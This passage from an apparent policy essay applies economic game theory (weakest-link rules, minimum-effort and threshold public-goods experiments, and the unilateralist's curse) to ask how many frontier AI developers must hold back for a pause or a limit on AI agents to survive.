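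A shared supplier can also reduce the number of actors able to break the restraint. If several developers relied on one company for computing power and could not replace it, that company could stop all of them. Foreign suppliers are losing this power over Chinese firms. Chang cites a Donghai Securities report that Chinese developers are adapting their largest models to run entirely on domestic chips.

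Governments can bring many more actors under one decision than suppliers can. While the US export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, the government decided whether anyone could use them. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). The count of actors falls when one rule binds several developers, not when the government's decision replaces one company's. The second step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the pace of AI. Amodei says some forms of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. A law that set the pace for every US developer, with inspectors able to see a breach, would bring the five US firms close to being one decider.

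China's government could likewise make its developers count as a single decider, but only for the limits that its rules cover. Export licensing, for instance, could stop Chinese firms from deploying their best models abroad while leaving them free to train better ones at home. China would then have one decider on deployment abroad but still four on training.

Rivalry between governments increases the number of actors able to break the restraint, because a government that fears falling behind may order its firms to continue even if they would rather stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic calls for a slower pace but also holds that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and it argued in May that the United States and its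 allies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

If no government interferes, any of nine developers could break the twelve-month stop. If the US and Chinese governments might each order their firms to break it, eleven parties could end it. If the US government binds its five firms and China's government does nothing, the US government and the four Chinese developers could each end it, which makes five. If both governments bind their firms, only the two governments could end it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the incident hotline that the White House has agreed to set up with China, but the hotline does not change these numbers because it gives neither government a duty to restrain anyone.

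Merging actors can make a defection worse, though. Parrack considers a case where China pools its computing power while the United States cannot. Fewer actors could then break the restraint, but the single Chinese actor would be a stronger competitor than any of the four firms it replaced.

The length of the limit determines whether China has to take part. A two-month stop involves a few US companies. Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than nearly every lag in the table. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

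## Testing whether a single breach is enough

Nine developers may each be able to break a twelve-month stop, but that number does not measure how much the others would lose if one did. One careless firm might cause the disaster that the other eight held back to prevent, or it might only take a few of their customers, in which case the stop would still be well worth keeping.

### How separate efforts combine

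In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules for combining individual efforts into a result the whole group shares. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people and X is the shared result.

| Rule | Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Neighbours pay into a fund for a playground |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Residents lock the shared front door of a block of flats |
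| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Friends each look for a restaurant, and all eat at the best one anyone finds |

Under the sum rule, a neighbour who gives less towards a playground still gets most of it, because the others have paid. Under the weakest-link rule, a resident who leaves the front door open can't rely on the others' care, because it no longer protects anyone. Under the best-shot rule, a friend who dislikes searching for a restaurant can leave it to somebody else. Hirshleifer therefore showed that groups fall short of the ideal by less under weakest link than under the sum rule, and by more under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on players who moved in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

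So a weakest link can be easier to maintain than it sounds, as long as the members want roughly the same thing. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models members who want different levels of effort. Each member matches the lowest effort among the others, but only up to the level it would choose for itself, so the member that gains least relative to its costs sets the level for everybody. Adding identical members doesn't change the system's reliability, but adding members with different costs lowers it, because a newcomer might have the highest costs. Under the sum rule, the same newcomers make the system more reliable, since the member with the lowest costs provides the effort.

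Many real cases lie between the sum and the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, covers them by ranking the efforts from smallest to largest and giving each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Every weight is 1 under the sum rule, while under the weakest-link rule w₁ is 1 and the others are 0. Between these cases, larger efforts get smaller weights. If each firm either keeps a limit (x = 1) or drops it (x = 0), the first breach does w₁ of damage, the second does w₂, and so on. An assessor can therefore ask what share of the worst possible damage the first breach does. With nine firms, that share is 100% for a pure weakest link and 11% for a pure sum.

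### Why caution wins in large groups

A group can fail at a weakest-link task even when nobody in it wants to cheat. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, showed this with what economists call the minimum-effort game. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, who reused the game, write its payoff in dollars as

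payoff = 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number) + 0.60

Suppose everyone picks 5. A player who switches to 6 pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, because the lowest number stays at 5. A player who switches to 4 saves 10 cents but loses 20 cents because the group's lowest number falls. Both moves lose money, so everyone picking 5 is an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for every other number, so the game has seven equilibria, which pay from $0.70 each when everyone picks 1 to $1.30 each when everyone picks 7.

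Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, but it is risky. A player who picks 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else picks 1, while a player who picks 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do. If people choose only between 7 and 1, picking 7 earns more on average only when the chance that all the others pick it is above 50%. With one partner, a player needs to be just over 50% sure that the partner will pick 7. With 15 others who decide independently, the player needs to be about 95.5% sure of each. If each is 90% likely to pick 7, the chance that all 15 do is 21%, and picking 7 earns about $0.35 on average, half of what picking 1 earns.

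Each of the five coding-agent firms gained by dropping the approval rule even if it was certain the others would keep it, so reassurance would not help. In the minimum-effort game, reassurance can help because cooperation fails through doubt, and a player who is certain the others will keep their effort high has no reason to lower their own.

### What happened when people played the game

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 people, who played it repeatedly and learned only their own earnings after each round. In all seven groups, the lowest number chosen was 1 from the fourth round on. Pairs did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together settled at 7.

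In one variation, the experimenters removed the cost of choosing high numbers. Players soon chose the highest number, but when the cost returned they went back to the lowest. A limit on AI agents that held while the agents were too unreliable to run unsupervised may fail in the same way once they become more reliable.

Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several studies of the game and its close variants. They show where groups stood in the fifth round:

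| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the harm comes from going from two players to three, so five developers is already a large group by this measure.

Weber then tried growing groups slowly, starting with two people, who nearly always settled at 7, and adding players, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions the newcomers saw every earlier result. When these groups reached 12 players, three were still at 7, three had a lowest number between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All five groups that started with 12 players fell to 1, as did all three groups whose newcomers knew nothing of the history. Growth was dangerous even when newcomers knew the history. Across all the growing groups, 24 of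 the 34 falls in the lowest number came just as someone joined. The group of frontier AI developers gains a member whenever a follower catches up, and a public record of who has kept a limit would give that newcomer a history to act on.

Talking can also help groups coordinate. Blume and Ortmann had groups of nine play eight rounds, and before each round every player could send a number to show what they planned to pick. The messages weren't binding, but they made it easier for groups to reach the best equilibrium. Weber notes that other studies found large groups hard to coordinate even when people could communicate.

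Blume and Ortmann also discuss the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that a promise carries no information if the speaker would have made it anyway. The objection matters more for the coding-agent firms than for the players. Elm earns more when its rivals keep the approval rule, so it would urge them to keep it whether or not it planned to keep it itself.

Groups also do better when they can choose their members. In *Efficient coordination in weakest link games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let players decide whom to play with, and the groups coordinated fully. Players who made high efforts shut out those who made low ones, and the excluded players learned to do better. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave and merge groups. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups that grew from small ones whose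 members did not panic at an occasional low number. Exclusion works in these games because the excluded player's effort stops counting, but a firm expelled from an AI agreement can still cause an accident that harms its former partners.

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments and concluded that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because people can usually talk, watch each other and meet again. This is fair for groups whose members all want to match each other. It does not help much with firms that gain by leaving, because the minimum-effort game excludes such gains by design.

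AI may itself make people doubt each other. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran an online experiment in April 2026 with people recruited through the University of Bonn. Each person in a group of four had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a shared one, and earned

payoff = 20 − (own hours) + 1.6 × (lowest hours in the group)

The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. The experimenters told 81 of them that the whole group was under the same ban, and told the other 80 that some group members might be using AI. Those told that others might be using AI put in 10.4 hours on average, about 18% less than the rest, who averaged 12.62.

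Participants expected the others to put in fewer hours (9.41 instead of 11.38), although Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that people would expect AI advice to steer the others towards the best equilibrium. About 85% of people in both conditions were still willing to match whatever the others did, so the possible use of AI seems to have changed their expectations but not their willingness to cooperate. Their doubts were reasonable, because when the researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times and Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours 95 times. The effect is modest and people played only once, so a company that faces the same rivals for years may still learn to trust them.

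The same participants also played a game that follows the sum rule and pays the same as the weakest-link game whenever all four people give the same amount. In groups where everyone was banned from using AI, the average contribution was 9.53 out of 20, compared with 12.62 in the weakest-link game. This agrees with Hirshleifer's prediction that people free-ride less when the lowest effort determines the outcome.

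### Which AI restraints are weakest links

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety work in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as a joint effort that needs broad participation, unsafe development in any one country as a weakest link, and a breakthrough in checking AI systems as a best shot. Restraints on agents can be sorted the same way, by purpose.

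| Purpose of the restraint | Closest rule | What one breach does |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a single catastrophic accident | Weakest link | Adds most of the remaining danger |
| Keep the weights of a dangerous model private | Weakest link | Lets anyone have the model for good |
| Delay the date when anyone has a capability | Weakest link, softened by lag | Cuts the delay to the defector's lag |
| Stop competitors from pressing each other to loosen limits | Between the sum and the weakest link | Depends on what the defector can do and how many customers it can serve |
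| Reduce routine losses from unapproved payments | Sum | Adds a small loss, mostly the defector's own |

In the third row, a twelve-month stop that a developer seven months behind ignores still delays the capability by about seven months.

None of the restraints in the table is a best shot, but the research that makes restraint easier often is. If one firm discovers a better automatic check on agents' actions, it can serve every firm that copies it, so it matters little if the others never look for one. But every firm has to use the check, because a single firm that doesn't can still have the accident.

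A single catastrophic accident is enough to do the harm, and other firms' care cannot make up for it. How closely this fits a pure weakest-link case depends on how likely a careless firm is to have such an accident. If nine careful firms each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.9%.

If a careless firm has a 60% chance of causing harm, one breach raises the total risk to 60%, and nine would raise it to almost 100%. The first breach therefore does about 60% of the damage that nine would do. If a careless firm has only a 5% chance, one breach raises the total risk to 5.8%, and nine would raise it to 37%. The first breach then does 13% of the damage, hardly more than under the sum rule, and the other eight firms still have strong reason to stay careful. Over ten years, though, a 5% annual chance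 adds up to 40%, and the first breach's share of the damage rises from 13% to 40%, so restraint depends more on the weakest link the longer it has to last.

A defector puts competitive pressure on its rivals only if its agent is good enough to do their customers' work and it has the computing power to serve those customers. Suppose Elm defects with an agent that can do 80% of the work customers want, but Elm has spare computing power for only another 10% of the market. Its four rivals together lose at most 10% of the market. The limit would be the same if Elm had unlimited computing power but its agent could do only 10% of the work. The smaller of the two figures is the most the rivals can lose, and they actually lose less because some customers dislike switching.

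Open-weight models raise this ceiling because any cloud company can run them for customers, whatever computing power their developers have. The best of them, such as Kimi K3, can do much of the work. If someone offers such a model with no approval step, the breach can spread to as many customers as want it.

The five-firm market follows the sum rule exactly, because each defection costs the firms that keep the approval rule the same amount. Even so, all five firms dropped the approval rule. A restraint that can survive one breach may still fail if every member has a reason to breach it.

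A limit can also serve two purposes that a single breach affects differently. Requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a live power-grid system is meant to prevent a catastrophic blackout and to stop firms from winning contracts by skipping the step. An assessor should judge each purpose separately, since a breach by a small firm might barely affect competition but still cause a blackout.

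### Questions that separate the cases

1. Could one defector cause the whole harm alone, and how likely is it to do so while the limit lasts?
2. Can anyone undo the harm, or confine it to the defector and its customers?
3. How much of the restricted work can the defector's agent do, and how much of the market can it serve?
4. Would a second breach do about as much damage as the first?
5. If the remaining firms knew that nobody else would leave, would they still be better off keeping the limit?

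A limit on selling agents that can break into computers without human help is close to a weakest-link case. One vendor that sells them to anybody could supply most of the attackers who want one, and nobody can take back stolen data. A second vendor would add little beyond lower prices, so the remaining firms protect few people by holding back.

If a rule requires coding agents to stop work overnight, the damage from breaches is closer to a sum. A firm that breaks the rule gains some customers, who can go back later, and a second firm that breaks it does about as much damage as the first. The last question then matters most, and answering it means working out how many firms have to hold back for the limit to be worth having.

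### How a wrong classification shows

Firms give up too early when they believe one breach makes a limit useless, even though each remaining firm's restraint still helps. They abandon the limit as soon as a small competitor leaves, and the collapse then looks like proof that one breach was enough. An assessor can check for this mistake by looking at the order of events. If firms left before the defector had won any noticeable business, they were reacting to losses they expected.

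Weber saw expectations work this way in one session, where the lowest number fell by one each time a player joined. Members came to expect the fall and lowered their own numbers in advance. This mistake also gives a minor firm more bargaining power than it deserves, because it can demand concessions by threatening to leave.

Treating a weakest-link problem as a sum is the more dangerous mistake, because the figures can look good until an accident happens. Eight of nine developers may have signed the agreement and serve 95% of the market, but the ninth can still cause the whole harm. Two warning signs are that near misses keep coming from firms outside the agreement and that extra care by members hardly changes the total risk. In the example where a careless firm has a 5% annual chance of a catastrophe, the eight careful firms could halve their own risk and the total would fall only from 5.8%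 to 5.4%.

The everyday use of "weakest link" can cause either mistake. Press reports called Meta the weakest link in the 2026 slowdown, meaning that it was the firm most likely to leave, but that does not determine how much its leaving would matter.

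## Working out how many must hold back

A limit on AI agents that holds after one breach may still fail after three. Economists use threshold games to study how many members a group can lose before it fails. In these games, the group succeeds only if enough members contribute, though not necessarily all of them.

### Why "nobody" and "exactly enough" are both stable

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed a basic version in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or gives nothing. If the number of contributions reaches a set level, called the provision point, everyone gets the benefit, including those who gave nothing. For a limit on AI agents, contributing means keeping to the limit.

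Suppose six firms sell coding agents, and businesses cannot tell which agents wait for a person's approval. Businesses trust coding agents with serious work only if at least four firms keep an approval rule. That trust is worth $10 million a month to each firm, whether or not it keeps the rule, and keeping the rule costs a firm $3 million a month.

If exactly four firms keep the rule, each of them is $7 million better off than it would be without the trust. A firm that dropped the rule would save $3 million but lose $10 million. The other two firms are $10 million better off and would only lose money by joining. No firm gains by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for no firm to keep the rule, because a firm that took it up alone would pay $3 million and gain nothing.

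A player is pivotal if the group reaches the provision point with its contribution and would miss it otherwise. When four firms keep the rule, all four are pivotal, but when five do, none is, and each would like to be the one that drops it. In the earlier five-firm market, a firm gained by dropping the rule whatever the others did, but here it gains only if it isn't pivotal.

The firms still have to agree on which four of the six will hold back. There are 15 possible combinations, and *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) notes that players find it hard to coordinate on one of so many equilibria. Talking helps players coordinate. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes let groups discuss a game of this kind, and the members organised themselves around exactly the number of contributors they needed.

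### Six firms that each hold with probability 0.8

A firm might intend to keep a limit and still drop it. Suppose each of the six firms has a 0.8 chance of keeping the limit for a year, and they decide independently.

| Firms that keep the limit | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.10 |

A limit that needs all six firms to hold back has a 26% chance of lasting the year. If it needs only four, so that two can defect, the chance is 90%. Once one firm has left, four of the remaining five must hold back, and the chance drops to 74%.

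The probability that each firm keeps the rule may not stay at 0.8, though. A firm is pivotal only if exactly three of the other five keep the rule, which has a probability of 0.20. Keeping the rule therefore brings a firm about $2 million a month on average but costs it $3 million. Firms that worked this out would start to leave, making the remaining ones more likely to be pivotal, until each was pivotal 30% of the time. At that point, each firm keeps the rule with probability 0.71, and the chance that at least four do is 76%.

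If the rule needed all six, a firm would be pivotal whenever the other five held, which has a probability of 0.33, and keeping the rule would be just profitable. Bolle proves more generally that players who are undecided in this way never do better, on average, than they would if success required everybody and everybody contributed. In the example, they gain about $5.5 million a month each instead of $7 million. Requiring everybody is also risky, since large groups in the weakest-link experiments nearly always fell to the lowest effort. But an assessor who makes a limit more forgiving on paper should expect each firm to keep it less reliably.

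### When firms leave together

Firms rarely decide independently. They share investors and watch the same rivals, and one release from abroad can frighten all of them in the same week.

Suppose that one year in five is bad, and that each firm keeps the limit with probability 0.4 in a bad year and 0.9 in any other year. The average probability is still 0.8.

| How the firms' choices are linked | All six hold | At least four hold |
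|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 90% |
| Bad years affect everyone | 43% | 82% |
| All stay or all leave | 80% | 80% |

When defections are correlated, a limit that needs every firm fails in fewer years, because the defections fall in the same years instead of being scattered over many. Correlation weakens a limit that can survive some defections, because the spare firms leave at the same time as the others. An assessor who has counted on spare firms should therefore look for single events that could push out three firms at once.

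### When the largest firm leaves

Counting firms also assumes that they matter equally. Suppose that one of the six has 45% of the market, another has 15% and the other four have 10% each, and that the limit works as long as the firms keeping it have at least 60% of the market. If the largest firm leaves, the other five have only 55%, so the limit fails. If the largest stays, all four 10% firms can leave and the limit still works.

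If each of the six firms has a 0.8 probability of staying, the limit holds with probability 0.796. That is almost exactly the probability that the largest firm stays, so the other five hardly affect the result.

Bolle calls such a player irreplaceable and gives the example of a cartel that cannot form without its two largest firms. An irreplaceable firm that is undecided about contributing expects no net gain from the limit, because it can never benefit without contributing. But if it can recover its costs whenever the limit fails, contributing is an optimal choice for it.

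### Rewards and refunds

In a threshold game with a refund, players get their contributions back if the group misses the provision point. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, give two reasons why people hold back their money: they hope to free-ride on a success, or they fear losing their contribution to a failure. A refund removes the fear, but people can still hope to free-ride.

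Groups in the laboratory still often fail. Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021), in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, put the usual success rate at 30% to 70% when players can choose how much to give. In the experiments they analyse, groups of five played 25 rounds. Each group needed to collect 125 units, and each player got 50 if the group succeeded.

| Units each player started with | Success with a refund | Success without |
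|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65% | 61% |
| 55 | 55% | 50% |
| 30 | 61% | 16% |

The refund made a large difference only to the poorest groups, which had to give up 125 of their 150 units. *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games* (Cartwright and Stepanova, 2015) likewise concludes that a refund helps only when players have little relative to the threshold. When they have more, the main obstacle seems to be agreeing on who gives how much.

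Some kinds of restraint by AI firms come with a natural refund. A company can drop an approval rule the day the agreement fails and lose nothing more, but it cannot get back the months lost by postponing a training run. By analogy with the experiments, this difference should matter little to a firm with years of cash and a great deal to one with a few months' worth. The refund may also need to be automatic, because refunds that people could choose afterwards did relatively poorly in an experiment in *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025).

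Players also give more when the benefit is large compared with the cost of the threshold, and when they can see that others have given. Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, found that groups did better when members contributed in turn than when they all decided at once. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* describes a test in which a university asked 3,000 households for donations. Raising the announced starting sum from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold. A few large developers that publicly commit first might similarly encourage the rest, although developers, unlike university donors, compete with one another.

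### Groups that face a shared loss

Most limits on agents exist to avoid a loss. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game to model that situation. Six players start with €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds €120 at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all risk losing it.

When the risk of loss was 90%, half of the groups reached the target. At 50% only one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing to a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So nearly all groups failed when succeeding with fair shares left players no better off than giving nothing and failing, and half failed even when it left them with five times as much. Firms whose managers think an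 agent disaster is unlikely are in the same position as the groups at 10% risk, whatever the true risk.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, studied a mathematical version in which players copy whoever is doing better. Without any risk of loss, contributors die out. With enough risk, they die out only if their share starts below a tipping level. If it starts above, it settles at a higher resting level where contributors and free-riders coexist. For the six equal firms, the same condition gives a tipping level of 48% and a resting level of 71%, the figure found above.

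Small groups that faced high risk and strict requirements did best in the model. Stricter requirements also raised the tipping level, which made cooperation harder to start. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many regional climate agreements might work better than one world summit. That conclusion applies poorly to AI disasters, because in the model each group can protect itself regardless of what other groups do.

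### What an unknown threshold does

Players in Milinski's game knew the target, but no one knows how many defectors it would take to break a limit on AI agents. That uncertainty may itself weaken cooperation.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, let 500 students, in groups of ten, buy chips for a common pool. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but the range in which it could lie varied.

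Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, so an expensive one cost its buyer €0.95 net. Within the range of possible thresholds, one more chip raised the group's chance of reaching the threshold by 1 divided by the width of the range. That saved its buyer €1.50 on average with a width of 10, but only €0.75 with a width of 20, which is less than the chip cost. The theory predicts that cooperation is possible up to a width of about 15.8 and collapses beyond it.

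| Threshold range | Value of one more chip | Groups certain to be safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | – | 80% | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 40% | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0% | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0% | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0% | 18% |

Earlier work had found that uncertainty about where the threshold lay mattered and also made people's promises much less reliable, while uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not matter.

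These students played the real game only once, whereas companies meet repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game like Milinski's. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups gave $120, the average. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to $108–$132, and 70% of those gave $120. Each version had only ten groups, so the increase from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that learned of the narrower range gave $132, even though this would have guaranteed their safety for $22 per player.

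In the example of six equal firms, a little more uncertainty about how many must hold back is enough to break the limit. Suppose the firms know only that the limit needs four, five or six of them, all equally likely. If five are holding back, the sixth raises the chance of success from two-thirds to certainty. That is worth $3.3 million a month to the sixth firm and costs it $3 million, so all six can hold. Now suppose they learn that three firms might also be enough, with all four numbers equally likely. The sixth firm then raises the chance only from three-quarters to certainty, which is worth $2.5 million. Every firm would now rather leave, so the limit would fail because the firms learned it might be easier to sustain.

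Uncertainty about how many must hold back does not always weaken a limit. In experiments by McBride (2003), people contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be pivotal, meaning that the group would fail without it. Wider uncertainty sometimes hindered the group, but not always. If five firms hold back and everyone knows that four are enough, no firm is pivotal, but if they suspect that five might be needed, each of them could be. However, *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that even slight uncertainty about the cost can leave the group short of the contributions it needs. The safest course for an assessor is to distrust a limit whose members disagree widely about how many of them must hold back.

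### Bounding the threshold for a limit on agents

An assessor usually can't find the exact provision point but can find its lowest and highest plausible values. When competition threatens a limit, these bounds come from market shares.

In the market with one 45% firm, the limit fails if defectors hold more than 40% of the market. On today's shares, it can lose all four of the 10% firms and still hold. But if each defector could grow by half within the year, two small defectors would still have less than 40% and three would have more. So the limit needs the largest firm plus one or two others if shares stay the same, or plus three others if defectors grow that much. If each firm has a 0.8 chance of holding back, the chance that the limit holds is 80% in the first case and 75% in the second. The uncertainty about the threshold matters much less than whether the largest firm holds back.

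How many developers must hold back depends on which market the assessor measures. A limit kept by US developers alone would have covered nearly all the agent products in the 2025 index, but only about 15% of the traffic on OpenRouter's busiest models in November 2026. The assessor should use something closer to the first figure for a limit on agents for large companies, and the second for a limit on agents that small startups build.

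When thousands of deployers each decide whether to hold back, the fraction that must do so matters more than the number. In the earlier payments example, a rule that needed all 5,000 firms to hold back was practically certain to fail, but one that needs 4,900 of them is practically certain to hold. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds a similar split in theory. As a group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls.

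For a limit that buys time, the bounds come from lags, because a developer further behind than the delay the others want does not have to hold back. Using the lags estimated earlier, a twelve-month stop on the most capable agents would need these developers:

| Delay that the stop has to secure | Who must hold back | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 5 |
| 6 months | Those five, and any of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba whose lag is under six months | 5–9 |
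| 9 months | All nine | 9 |

The middle row is awkward because the number of developers who must hold back could be any of five values, and each Chinese developer can believe that its own restraint isn't needed. Better measurements of lag in the particular capability would narrow the range, as would aiming for four months, if that is long enough to be useful.

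## Estimating the chance that someone misjudges the risk and goes ahead

Some firms drop a limit for money, while others do it with good intentions because they wrongly conclude that the danger is small. If a single breach is enough to cause the harm, the limit holds only if no firm makes that mistake.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They found that when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the act happens more often than it should. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly expected the rabbits to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

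### From one firm's error to the group's

Suppose five developers each have an agent that can work for a week without supervision, and all five have agreed to hold it back. Releasing it would in fact do more harm than good, and each developer has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If n developers judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

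1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of misjudging the risk and releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty. Repeated decisions also raise the chance. If the five developers each decide whether to release six successive models, they make 30 judgements, and the chance of at least one wrong release is 79% if those judgements are all independent.

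Bostrom and colleagues also model where p comes from. A step has a true value V, which is negative if the step harms the common good. Each actor estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, an actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. With five actors, the chance that someone goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

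| True value of the step | One actor errs | At least one of 5 | At least one of 9 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 96% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 79% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 19% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

In this model, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, which causes trouble even though nobody is biased or selfish. The average of five estimates is more accurate than a single estimate, but the highest of five errors averages about +1.16, enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly good. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth in an auction tends to win it and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

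The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one mistake is enough to break restraint. In the market where four of six firms had to hold back, the limit would fail only if at least three misjudged the risk. If each firm independently has a 16% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one does is 65%, but the chance that three or more do is only 6%.

### How far apart the judgements are

Clearly terrible steps rarely go ahead in the table because the errors are small enough that hardly anyone mistakes those steps for good ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a step worth −2 goes ahead 58% of the time, as often as a step worth −1 does when the standard deviation is 1.

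Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions already deal with the curse in many areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later trials are meant to catch the dangers. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI falls into all three categories. Data on rare disasters are scarce, so people rely on their own models and reach very different views.

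Estimates of AI risk differ widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of over 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51.4% saw at least a 10% likelihood of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. If the developers' agreement made sense only when that likelihood was at least 10%, about half of these researchers would see no need for it. The surveys asked about AI in general, so they can't be used to estimate p for one product. Still, with researchers this divided, a value as low as 0.05 seems optimistic.

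Judgements can differ even about the same release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can release a new model to everyone at once or give it to cyber defenders first. Because estimates of what each model can do are uncertain, the calculation runs 150 times per model with values drawn from the plausible range. Giving defenders a head start came out best in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the model, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 95%. If five developers each worked from a single run, the chance that at least one would not find the head start best would be between 23% and 67%.

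Developers also have to guess what their rivals will do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that withholding a model delays only the actors who have no other route to a comparable capability. So two developers with identical safety tests can disagree about a release because one expects an open-weight equivalent in three months and the other expects one in a year.

### When any one actor can block a good step

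The curse also works in reverse, when one party can block something that all the others support. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. Similarly, a single signatory can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

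If a limit on AI agents is worth +1, each of five developers wrongly refuses to sign it with probability of about 0.16. If all five must sign, the limit fails to start 58% of the time. If any signatory can also end it, and all five reassess it a year later, the chance that it starts and survives the reassessment is only 18%. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects against a bad agreement but makes a good one much less likely.

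### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

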